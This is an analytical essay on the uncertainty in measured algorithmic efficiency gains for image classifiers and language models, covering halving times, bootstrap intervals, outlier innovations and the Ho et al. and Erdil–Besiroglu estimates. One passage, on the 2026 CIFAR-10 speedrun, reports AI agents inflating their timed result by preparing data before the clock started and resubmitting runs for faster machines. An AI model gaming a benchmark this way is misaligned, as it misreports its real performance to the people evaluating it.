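# Uncertainty and outliers in measured algorithmic efficiency gains for vision and language models

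## What an algorithmic efficiency gain is and what its error range describes

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a neural network to a given level of performance has fallen year after year. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress. It comes from better network designs, better training procedures and, in most measurements, better training data. It is separate from the other major source of improvement in AI, which is developers using more computation to train each model. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a landmark image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) later estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved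 roughly every eight months.

Estimates of this kind have very wide error ranges. The research group Epoch AI collected the published figures for language models and found error bars spanning about 1.1× to 300× a year across studies. Researchers also disagree about where the progress came from. A few innovations may account for most of it, above all the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. The gains from these innovations may be outliers, or just the largest in the same distribution as other gains. The width of the error range is mostly irrelevant to which of these is true.

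### Gains and rates

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers commonly compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate this gain for techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but the same procedure applies to other methods. A researcher trains one model with compute C under the old method and another with the same C under the new method, and records the performance of each. The researcher then estimates the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new method's higher performance. The gain is C′/C.

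Suppose a lab uses 10²¹ FLOP on an old method and the same amount on a new one, and the old method would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the new one's result. The efficiency gain is 2, meaning the new method needs half as much compute for the same result.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. If a lab adopts a method that doubles efficiency and also triples its training compute, its effective compute rises sixfold. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in training compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain in image classification. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, rightly, because it applies a gain measured on one task to quite different ones. Effective compute always depends on how performance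 is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute in regulation, gives the example of a model with "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", and warns that effective compute is harder to measure than training compute.

Rates of progress usually appear as a halving time, the number of months T in which the compute for a fixed performance falls by half. The gain per year, or annual efficiency factor, is then

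2^(12/T).

A halving time of 2 months means an efficiency gain of 2⁶, or 64×, a year. A halving time of 8 months means about 2.8× a year, and 22 months about 1.5×. Error ranges are easy to misread because equal changes in halving time don't produce equal changes in the annual gain. Shortening an 8-month halving time by 6 months raises the annual gain more than twentyfold, while lengthening it by 14 months only about halves the gain. Averages also depend on which measure is used. The midpoint between 2 and 22 months is 12 months, or 2× a year, but the midpoint between 64× and 1.5× is about 33× a year.

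### Loss and scaling laws

For image classifiers, performance normally means accuracy on a standard set of pictures. For language models, it usually means loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as interchangeable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and notes that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A rate of progress computed from loss therefore excludes any gains from that later stage.

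Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models grow, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is a floor that scaling cannot remove. A, B, α and β are constants that the analyst fits to data. Training compute is roughly 6ND. With such a curve, an analyst can calculate C′, the compute the old method would have needed, without doing the training run.

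To bring in progress over time, Ho and colleagues multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A newer model then behaves as if it were bigger, and had read more, than it really is. Because compute is proportional to the product of N and D, the two growth rates add:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

If better methods doubled a model's effective size every 24 months and its effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

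### Fitting published models or retraining them

Ho and colleagues' approach is observational. They fit a rate of progress to a few hundred models that other people trained, using each model's date, size and score. In a simpler variant, which Epoch AI describes as "lines on a graph", researchers pick a performance level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure the slope. Both variants cover real models at real scales, and their estimates include every improvement, even small tricks nobody thought to list.

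The estimates also include the effects of everything else that changed. Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so the two effects are hard to separate, and researchers may have gradually adopted testing methods that make models look better. Epoch AI attributes most of the uncertainty to a shortage of good data, since developers often do not disclose training compute and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Ho and colleagues say that their method cannot give reliable figures for short periods or single innovations, and that experiments are better for measuring the latter.

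In an experimental study, researchers train models with both the old and new methods and compare them. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of the 2012 original, and counted the operations this took. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or reverted components of a small transformer, which is called an ablation. They then trained older and newer designs at a range of sizes to see whether the gap between them grew with size.

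Experiments can also separate sources of gain that the observational method measures together. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, crossed public model recipes with public datasets, both from 2019 to 2025, and found a larger gain from the data than from the recipes. The gains that observational studies call "algorithmic" therefore include gains from better data.

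Retraining models for these controlled experiments is expensive, so experimenters use small models and extrapolate, sometimes a very long way. Their results also depend on how carefully they tune each method. When Hernandez and Brown made the size of the training steps shrink more smoothly, a change they considered minor, their measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, as much as it does from many of the innovations under study.

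### Three kinds of spread

An interval such as "2 to 22 months" normally describes uncertainty about the average rate of progress over the whole period. Better data narrow the interval, even if progress was uneven.

The main observational studies hardly measure how the pace of progress varies from year to year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, assumed a constant rate because they had too few models from the early years to fit each year separately, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published for its own models and found that loss (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Those figures do not hold compute fixed, so the sevenfold acceleration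 may reflect larger training runs as well as better methods.

Gains also vary between individual innovations, and their distribution shows how many are worth 1.1×, how many 2×, and whether any are worth 50×. Gundlach and colleagues found that this distribution was skewed. Among the changes whose gain did not depend on model size, most contributed less than 1.5× and a handful approached or exceeded 2×. The question of outliers is about this distribution, and an interval around the average rate gives almost no information about it.

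A hypothetical field shows why. Every innovation in it has a gain of exactly 1.1×, and eleven arrive each year. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9, each year, which is a halving time of roughly eight months. But the records are poor, so an analyst can only place the halving time between 2 and 22 months, which corresponds to anything from four to 44 innovations a year. The interval is this wide even though no innovation in the field has a gain above 1.1×.

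Suppose a field makes no progress for nine years, and then in the tenth a single discovery cuts the compute needed 1,024-fold. The average gain over the decade is 2× a year. An analyst with good measurements at both ends would report that average with a narrow error range, which would not show that the whole gain came from one discovery.

The two kinds of spread are related in one respect. Projecting the rate forward requires the long-run average, and a field that depends on rare jumps offers very few events from which to estimate it. Large jumps can therefore produce a wide interval, but so can bad data, and the width alone does not show which is the cause.

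Treating the difference between two labs' models as a steady rate of progress can give absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction happened every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

### How a bootstrap interval works

Many of these intervals come from a procedure called the bootstrap. From a dataset of, say, 100 published models, the analyst draws 100 models at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some models turn up two or three times, and on average about 37 do not turn up at all. The analyst refits the formula to this new set, records the halving time, and repeats the process many times. The 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded halving times.

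Erdil and Besiroglu used resampling because textbook error formulas assume that estimates scatter evenly around one best answer, and theirs did not. Their model had several quite different solutions that fitted the data about equally well, and in 2 to 5% of the resamples the fit settled on a different one. They ran 100 rounds, as did Ho and colleagues for their estimate of the transformer's gain. With so few rounds, the two or three most extreme refits on each side determine the ends of a 95% interval, so those ends are only rough estimates.

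A bootstrap also assumes that the formula is correct. When Ho and colleagues pooled the results of their ten best-performing formulas, the interval widened at both ends. It also treats each model as a separate piece of evidence, but models from one paper share most of their techniques, so Ho and colleagues kept at most three per paper. Finally, a bootstrap only resamples the existing dataset. If no innovation in the dataset produced a 100× efficiency gain, no resample will contain one, and the bootstrap can't estimate how likely such an innovation would be.

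### Logarithms and outliers

In the simple case, efficiency gains multiply, so a 10× innovation and a 2× innovation together give 20×. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which lets researchers divide the credit between innovations. On a logarithmic scale, the 10× innovation accounts for 77% of the total gain. Without logarithms, the split would depend on the order, since the 2× innovation raises efficiency by 1 (from 1 to 2) if it comes first and by 10 (from 10 to 20) if it comes second. Real innovations do not always multiply this way. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they tested, the joint gain was less than half the product of the individual gains.

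Logarithms are also the natural scale for judging whether a gain is an outlier, meaning one too large to be plausible under the distribution that fits the others. The answer depends heavily on which distribution that is. Suppose the median innovation is worth 1.3×, and the logarithms of the gains follow a bell curve in which one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5. A gain of 10× or more should then occur about once in four million innovations, and anyone who saw one would have to conclude that it came from a different distribution. If the gains instead follow a power law with the same median, the probability of large values falls much more slowly. The spread of the logarithms hardly changes, but a gain of 10× or more now occurs about once in 440 innovations, and a record of 100 innovations has roughly a one-in-five chance of containing at least one.

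Whether an innovation counts as an outlier also depends on the amount of training compute. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the size of the training run, and the transformer appears to be one of them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which an innovation is worth 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵ FLOP. At the smaller scale it would be among the many changes worth less than 1.5×, but at the larger scale it would be well above them.

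The measured gain also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The transformers' gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, the standard language-model design before the transformer. The gain stays at 2× when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

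## Image classification: a halving time of nine months, or anywhere from four to 25

Most measurements of efficiency in image classification use ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers have tested new designs on ImageNet since 2012, when the strong results of a neural network called AlexNet set off the current wave of interest in deep learning. Two studies used these comparable scores to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed accuracy falls. The first estimated a halving time of 16 months, and the second estimated nine months, with a range of four to 25.

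### The 44-fold fall since AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown took as their target the top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained public re-implementations of 14 later designs, with few changes to the suggested settings, and counted the epochs (full passes through the training images) each needed to match AlexNet. The developers of a fifteenth design, EfficientNet, supplied their own count. Training compute is the product of the operations per image, the images per epoch and the number of epochs.

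AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four epochs at 0.39 billion, which is where the 44-fold fall comes from. Five networks held the efficiency record along the way:

| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Step from previous record | Share of total gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× | 39% |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11× | 2.6× | 25% |
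| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21× | 1.9× | 16% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× | 1.2× | 5% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44× | 1.8× | 15% |

Only the first two steps exceed 2×, and no single step dominates. Each row is a whole network that combines several ideas, so the table shows the gains between successive records, not the gains from individual innovations. The networks also saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, though each epoch took 2.6 times as much compute. ShuffleNet v1 needed 3.8 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, and each took 5.5 times less compute.

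No model set a new record between 2014 and 2017, even though ResNet appeared in 2015. ResNet's shortcuts between layers made much deeper networks trainable, and its descendants dominated the field for years. But ResNet-50 was too big for this target, and needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it to a more suitable size, its efficiency rose 2.1-fold, which would have put it narrowly ahead of GoogLeNet. Two other large networks, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet itself. An innovation that matters a lot at high accuracy can help little or not at all at AlexNet's level.

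Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, is a similar case. Its inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to match Inception, the design behind GoogLeNet, 14-fold, which is more than any step in the table. But the whole gain from GoogLeNet to ShuffleNet v2, which had batch normalization, shortcuts and sparser connections, was only 5.8×, so the full 14× can't have carried over to AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown tried to measure batch normalization's contribution by training a ShuffleNet without it, but the network failed to learn at all.

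The 44× also depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× and the halving time about 18 months. But two other choices make later progress look smaller than it was. Only AlexNet had settings tuned for AlexNet's accuracy, since developers of later networks tuned theirs for their final scores. The copy of AlexNet also had better starting weights than the original.

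As a check, the authors repeated the exercise at ResNet-50's accuracy (92.9% top-5) and found a tenfold fall and a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that it was so close to 16 months. However, the 17-month figure relies on a single pair of networks, so it is weak evidence that the choice of target doesn't matter.

The measurement also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any efficiency gain from AlexNet itself. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the first system to reach a new level of performance might represent an efficiency gain of 100× or more, although they did not measure one. AlexNet is an obvious candidate for an outlier in image classification, but a series that uses it as the baseline cannot show whether it was one.

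### A formula for 124 published models

Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset has 124 ImageNet models, with no more than three from any paper, and uses the scores that developers reported in their own papers. They left out re-implementations, whose scores they found unreliable, and models that came from automated architecture search, which excluded designs such as EfficientNet. Most papers do not state training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it, either by counting operations or from the hardware and training time. When they used hardware and training time, they often had to assume that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed.

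They then fitted this formula, in which P is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is right:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is the effective compute budget and D the effective data budget, both on a logarithmic scale:

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

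The formula expresses compute and images as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Because it multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy even when the other is plentiful. The fitted values give AlexNet an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to its real score of about 63%.

The halving time follows from the two α slopes. A year of better methods adds α_year to C, and halving the compute subtracts α_compute × ln 2. The two cancel after

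T = ln 2 × α_compute/α_year years.

The best-fit values are 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which gives a halving time of 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, the average over their bootstrap refits, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. Their estimate is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.5× per year, with a range from 1.4× to 10×.

They use the same formula to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to higher accuracy. They swap in the newer model's date, compute and data one at a time, in every possible order, and average the improvement from each (the Shapley value method). Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a network from 2016, better algorithms account for 71% of the improvement and compute for the rest. Between AlexNet and a large transformer from 2020, the split is 44% algorithms, 44% compute and 12% data. Nearly all of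 the algorithms' share comes from making better use of compute. The yearly gain in the use of data, β_year, is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why the range is so wide

Most of the width of the halving-time interval comes from uncertainty in α_year. The 95% interval for α_year runs from 0.028 to 0.212, nearly an eightfold range, while the range for α_compute is about threefold. Because the halving time is calculated by dividing by α_year, low values produce very long halving times, so the interval extends much further above nine months than below.

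The slope over time depends heavily on the earliest models, and the dataset has few of them. Individual models also scatter around the fitted curve. At AlexNet's accuracy, one standard deviation of this scatter equals a factor of about 2.7 in compute, or roughly a year of progress, so a model 2× more efficient than its contemporaries would not be unusual.

The data terms are also hard to estimate. Many of the models were trained on the same 1.28 million pictures, so the dataset contains little information about how much extra pictures help. When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the formula without restrictions, around 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for these terms. They therefore added priors, penalties that pull each parameter toward zero unless the data support another value. The priors on the slopes are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.3, a width chosen because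 it gave the best predictions for models left out of the fit. This is a mild restriction for slopes of around 0.15, but the estimate was unstable without it.

The authors report in the main text that the priors stopped the fit from jumping between distant solutions, but they write in an appendix that 2 to 5% of refits still jumped, depending on the version of the formula. With only 100 refits, that is two to five refits, enough to determine one end of the interval if they all fell on the same side.

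The paper gives different ends for this range in different places, a sign of how loosely they are fixed. Another passage puts the ratio α_year/α_compute at 101% a year, with an interval of 25% to 215%, which converts to a halving time of 8.2 months and a range of 3.9 to 34. The central estimate hardly changes, but the slow end rises by almost nine months, though in annual gains that is only a shift from 1.4× to 1.3×. The paper also labels its intervals inconsistently, as 95% in the abstract and results but 90% in the appendix and the text beside the parameter estimates. If 90% is correct, a 95% interval would be wider.

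There were also too few early models to test whether progress was steady, so the formula assumes a straight line. If efficiency had jumped fivefold in 2015 and then barely improved for three years, the fit would have spread the jump over the whole period.

### Higher targets give shorter halving times

Erdil and Besiroglu also used their formula to calculate the halving time for particular levels of accuracy:

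| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

A halving time of 0.67 months would mean a gain of about 250,000× a year, which nobody thinks image classifiers achieved. The number comes from asking how much compute an old method would need to do something it could barely do.

In the formula, a model's accuracy cannot exceed σ(D), a limit set by its data, however much compute it has. With ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, the fitted limit is about 86% for the methods of 2012 and 88% for those of 2023. To reach 84%, close to the limit, a 2012 method would have needed roughly 450 million times AlexNet's compute, and a 2022 method about 55 times. To reach 88%, the older methods would have needed infinite compute. When the limit rises past such a target, the required compute falls from infinite to finite, and the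 halving time shrinks toward zero.

So a hard enough target can make a threshold-based estimate almost arbitrarily short. But the choice of target does not explain most of the gap between Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu's nine. Erdil and Besiroglu give AlexNet's low accuracy as one of two main reasons for the gap, yet their own table has a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, just below AlexNet's level. The easy target therefore accounts for perhaps a month or two of the seven-month difference.

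Their second reason is that old networks run faster in new software, which would hide part of the progress when someone re-implements them. This also seems doubtful, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster software library does not change how many operations a network needs. Faster software could affect only the models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu had inferred from training time. The better starting weights in the AlexNet copy, and the lack of tuning in later networks for such a low target, are more plausible causes. The two results may not conflict, since 16 months is well inside the interval of four to 25, as Epoch AI points out.

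### Newer measurements

Both figures remain in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the 44-fold fall and the 16-month halving time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses nine months, with the range of four to 25 months, as one of its estimates of how fast efficiency improves.

The most recent measurements come from a much smaller task, CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Enthusiasts compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on it in the shortest time. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, lists earlier records equivalent to 10.4 seconds in 2019 and 6.3 seconds in 2023 on an Nvidia A100 chip. Later entries cut the time to 2.59 and then 1.98 seconds. In July 2026 the company Fulcrum, in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, reported 1.83 seconds with a method that Anthropic's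 model Claude Fable 5 devised.

The time has therefore halved about every three years since 2019, slower than even the slowest rate in the ImageNet interval. Little follows from this, because the 2019 record already came from a heavily optimized program and few people work on the problem. The time also depends on how well a program uses the chip. One of Jordan's steps cut the time by 14% without changing the mathematics of the training.

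His paper is more useful for seeing how much each improvement contributed, because he added them one by one. The first change was to set the network's first layer in advance, using statistics of small patches from the training images. This cut training from 45 epochs to 21, a gain of 2.1×. Five more changes cut it to 18, 13.5, 12, 10.8 and 9.9 epochs, each a gain of between 1.1× and 1.3×.

Jordan also found that most of these gains add rather than multiply. Choosing different starting weights saved three epochs when he made the change in an early version of the program, and removing it from the finished program made training 2.9 epochs longer. The savings are about the same in epochs, but as a factor the gain is 1.17× in the first case and 1.29× in the second. The apparent size of an innovation can depend on how much the method has already improved, which makes it harder to rank innovations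 by their factors.

He also compared his program with the best CIFAR-10 network of 2011, which used 26 times as many operations and reached only 80.5% accuracy. The efficiency gain over those 13 years must be larger than 26×, because the older network never came near 94%.

The 2026 record shows that measured gains can also be inflated by exploiting how a program is timed. Fulcrum had AI agents try to beat the 1.98-second program, and Fable's runs appeared to improve on it by about 22%. Some of that came from preparing data before the clock started, or from resubmitting the same program in the hope of getting a faster machine. After the researchers removed such tricks, the best run was 7.6% faster. The real improvement came from training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later, a method that ImageNet competitors had used for years.

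### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

Until 2020 nearly all leading image classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. This design builds in the useful assumptions that neighboring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, largely dropped these assumptions. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, processes them as a language model processes words, and has to learn how the patches relate.

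"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared seven ResNets with six vision transformers, all pre-trained on 303 million images from a private Google collection. The transformers needed about 2 to 4 times less compute to reach the same average performance on five test sets. If that gain came from the transformer design alone, it would be among the larger efficiency gains recorded since AlexNet.

The advantage disappears when data is scarce. On a random subset of nine million pictures, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar cost, and it pulled ahead only at 90 million or more. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) found the same pattern. When trained only on ImageNet's standard pictures, two families of convolutional networks beat the plain vision transformer at every size. With a larger training set, a vision transformer whose first few layers were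 convolutional did best. The gap can be very large when researchers skip pre-training. In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (2026), two vision transformers reached 30% and 41% top-5 accuracy after 40 epochs on a small ImageNet set, while the convolutional networks exceeded 94%.

A fair test at large scale needs a convolutional network that is as modern as the transformer. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, using NFNet, a convolutional design from about the same time as the first vision transformers. They pre-trained it on roughly four billion labeled images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The largest model reached 90.3% top-1 accuracy after 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, or 90.4% with an extra fine-tuning technique. Two published vision transformers that scored 90.2% and 90.3%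 would have needed an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 core hours on the same chips.

That small advantage for the convolutional network depends on the hardware. On the older TPU-v3 chips, the transformers took 210,000 and 230,000 core hours, while Smith and colleagues estimate 250,000 for NFNet (the paper prints "250", evidently omitting the thousands). Each design therefore takes 10 to 20% fewer core hours on one of the two chips. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the transformer scores come from other teams, who used a slightly smaller version of the image dataset, but a real advantage of 2 to 4 times should still have been visible. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is "no strong evidence" that pre-trained vision transformers do better in a fair comparison, and they complain that many papers compare vision transformers with the original ResNet.

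Much of the transformer's apparent gain in vision thus seems to come from comparing it with an old baseline. Convolutional networks had improved too, partly through better training. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, likewise notes that ResNets trained with modern procedures reach accuracy similar to the vision transformer's. The 2020 transformer shows a gain of 2 to 4 times over the 2015 ResNet but almost none over NFNet.

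Convolutional networks and vision transformers are still close together on standard ImageNet in results from 2026. *Vision-TTT* (2026) lists a convolutional network, RegNetY-4G, at 80.0% accuracy with 4 billion operations per image, and a vision transformer, DeiT-S, at 79.8% with 4.6 billion. It also lists the convolutional ConvNeXt-T at 82.1% with 4.5 billion. *A Case for Axis-Decoupled, Channel-Primary Vision Transformers without Auxiliary Modules* (2026) introduces a transformer that also scores 82.1%, with 4.2 billion operations, and its authors claim only parity with fewer parameters. These counts cover processing one image once and exclude the number of training epochs, so two networks with equal counts can still differ severalfold in training compute.

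## Language models: the eight-month estimate and its widening interval

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the ImageNet method to language models published between 2012 and 2023. Their central estimate, a halving time of about eight months, has hardly changed since the paper's first version in March 2024, but the interval around it has widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. A later criticism suggests that the true rate could lie outside even the wider range.

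### The data and the formula

The team collected perplexity scores for about 410 models from 226 papers, measured on three standard collections of text. Two of these, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set. The third, Penn Treebank, is an older collection of newspaper text. The analysis needed each model's score, date, parameter count and training data size, which were all available for around 231 models. The team left out models that look up text in a database, learn from a larger model or come from automated architecture search, because these probably scale differently.

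They then fitted the scaling law with two extra terms for the passage of time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The floor E is missing because the data could not pin it down. Each year of better methods shrinks the two parts of the loss by fixed percentages, which the analyst converts into equivalent growth in model size and data. The halving times, in years, are

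T(parameters) = ln 2 × α/α_year

T(data) = ln 2 × β/β_year

Effective compute grows at the combined rate r = α_year/α + β_year/β, so the halving time for compute is ln 2/r.

In the version that appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later in 2024, the best fit has β = 0.030 and β_year = 0.038. Doubling the training data therefore cuts the data part of the loss by about 2%. A year of progress cuts it by 3.7%, equivalent to 1.8 doublings of the data. The ratio α_year/α is almost exactly zero. Together with β_year/β, it gives a halving time of 6.6 months, close to the median of 6.1 months over the bootstrap refits.

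A ratio of two such small numbers is sensitive to small errors in either. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. If β_year stays at 0.038, a year of progress is equivalent to 2.7 doublings of the data at the low end of that interval and 1.1 at the high end.

### Choosing among 90 specifications

Ho and colleagues compared 15 formulas, including the one above. Some allow progress only in the use of parameters, or only in the use of data. Others give each text collection its own constants, give transformers their own scaling exponents, or let the exponents change over time. The researchers tried each formula with six strengths of the penalty that pulls parameters toward zero, which makes 90 combinations. They scored each combination by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted it to all the models but one, predicted the loss of the model left out, and repeated this for every model.

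The scores are good evidence that methods improved, since a formula with no progress over time had an average squared error of about 0.063, against 0.047 for the preferred one. They provide little evidence about how methods improved, because 14 of the 15 formulas scored between 0.042 and 0.050 at their best setting. The formula with no progress in the use of parameters scored 0.047, and the one with no progress in the use of data scored 0.046, so the dataset can't show which of the two improved.

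The formula with the lowest error, 0.042, estimates a separate rate of progress for each text collection. Ho and colleagues chose a formula with slightly higher error because it has fewer parameters and gives a single rate. This is a reasonable choice, but the scores leave real doubt about which formula is right, so they also pooled the refits from many formulas.

### From 5–14 months to 2–22 months

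| Version | Estimate | Median (months) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Annual gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred formula | 8.4 | not given | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.4×) |
| Preprint | Ten best fits, pooled | 7.8 | not given | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9× (1.6× to 260×) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 3.9× (1.8× to 32×) |
| NeurIPS | All formulas, pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 3.0× (1.4× to 10,000×) |

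Between the versions, the team rechecked the data and corrected errors, which moved the preferred formula's median from 8.4 to 6.1 months. This raised the annual gain from 2.7× to 3.9×, a change the team describes as well within its earlier uncertainty.

The NeurIPS version also uses a different pooling method. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of formula and penalty, and one formula could appear several times. By the scores in the NeurIPS version, the ten best combinations contain only four different formulas. The NeurIPS version pools each formula once, at its best penalty, so its interval reflects more of the disagreement between formulas and is wider.

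Much of the apparent jump from 5–14 to 2–22 months arises because the preprint's abstract gives the interval for the preferred formula, while the later abstract gives the one for the pooled formulas. The preprint's pooled interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months. The slow end of the preferred formula's interval moved by only half a month between versions.

The main text of the NeurIPS version calls 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix call it a 90% interval. The 90% label must be right, because a footnote gives the 95% range as 0.9 to 24.6 months. Ho repeats the mistake in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), restating the result as 3× a year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Those ends correspond to the 90% interval with 1.7 months rounded up to 2, and the rounding alone lowers the fast end from about 133× to 64×. Epoch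 AI's web summary of the paper still gives the original 5 to 14 months.

In the same essay, Ho reports that Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has also criticized the method, found a bug in the paper's code. Ho says the bug did not change the numbers very much.

### Nine years of compounding

Ho and colleagues calculate that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. This comes from extending the 7.5-month halving time over nine years, and small differences in the halving time become enormous over such a period:

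| Halving time (months) | Where it comes from | Doublings in nine years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | Slow end of the pooled 90% interval | 4.8 | 28× |
| 7.5 | Pooled median | 14.4 | 22,000× |
| 6.1 | Median of the preferred formula | 17.7 | 210,000× |
| 1.7 | Fast end of the pooled 90% interval | 63.5 | about 10¹⁹× |

The last row is impossible, because it implies that a model that took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train in 2014 would have taken about one arithmetic operation in 2023. Ho and colleagues write that they are skeptical of the fast end of the interval and include it for transparency. The two medians also differ tenfold, so 22,000× is a rough figure even ignoring the interval. The preprint gives the same 22,000×, although its pooled median of 7.8 months implies only about 15,000× over nine years.

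No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues say this is expected, because such a gain could be observed only if someone in 2014 had trained a very large model with the methods of the time, and nobody did. They also warn that some innovations help only large models, so the figure does not mean a modern lab could match a 2014 model with 22,000 times less compute. In later experiments at small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100×.

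A more direct check gives a slower rate of progress. Ho and colleagues looked for models that matched the loss of an earlier model and measured how fast their training compute fell. It halved every 11.7 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and every 16.6 months for those that matched a later transformer called ALiBi. The preprint gave 14.9 months for Megatron-LM and 5.9 months for GPT-2, so this method, which the team did not rely on, depends heavily on the target model and on corrections to a handful of data points.

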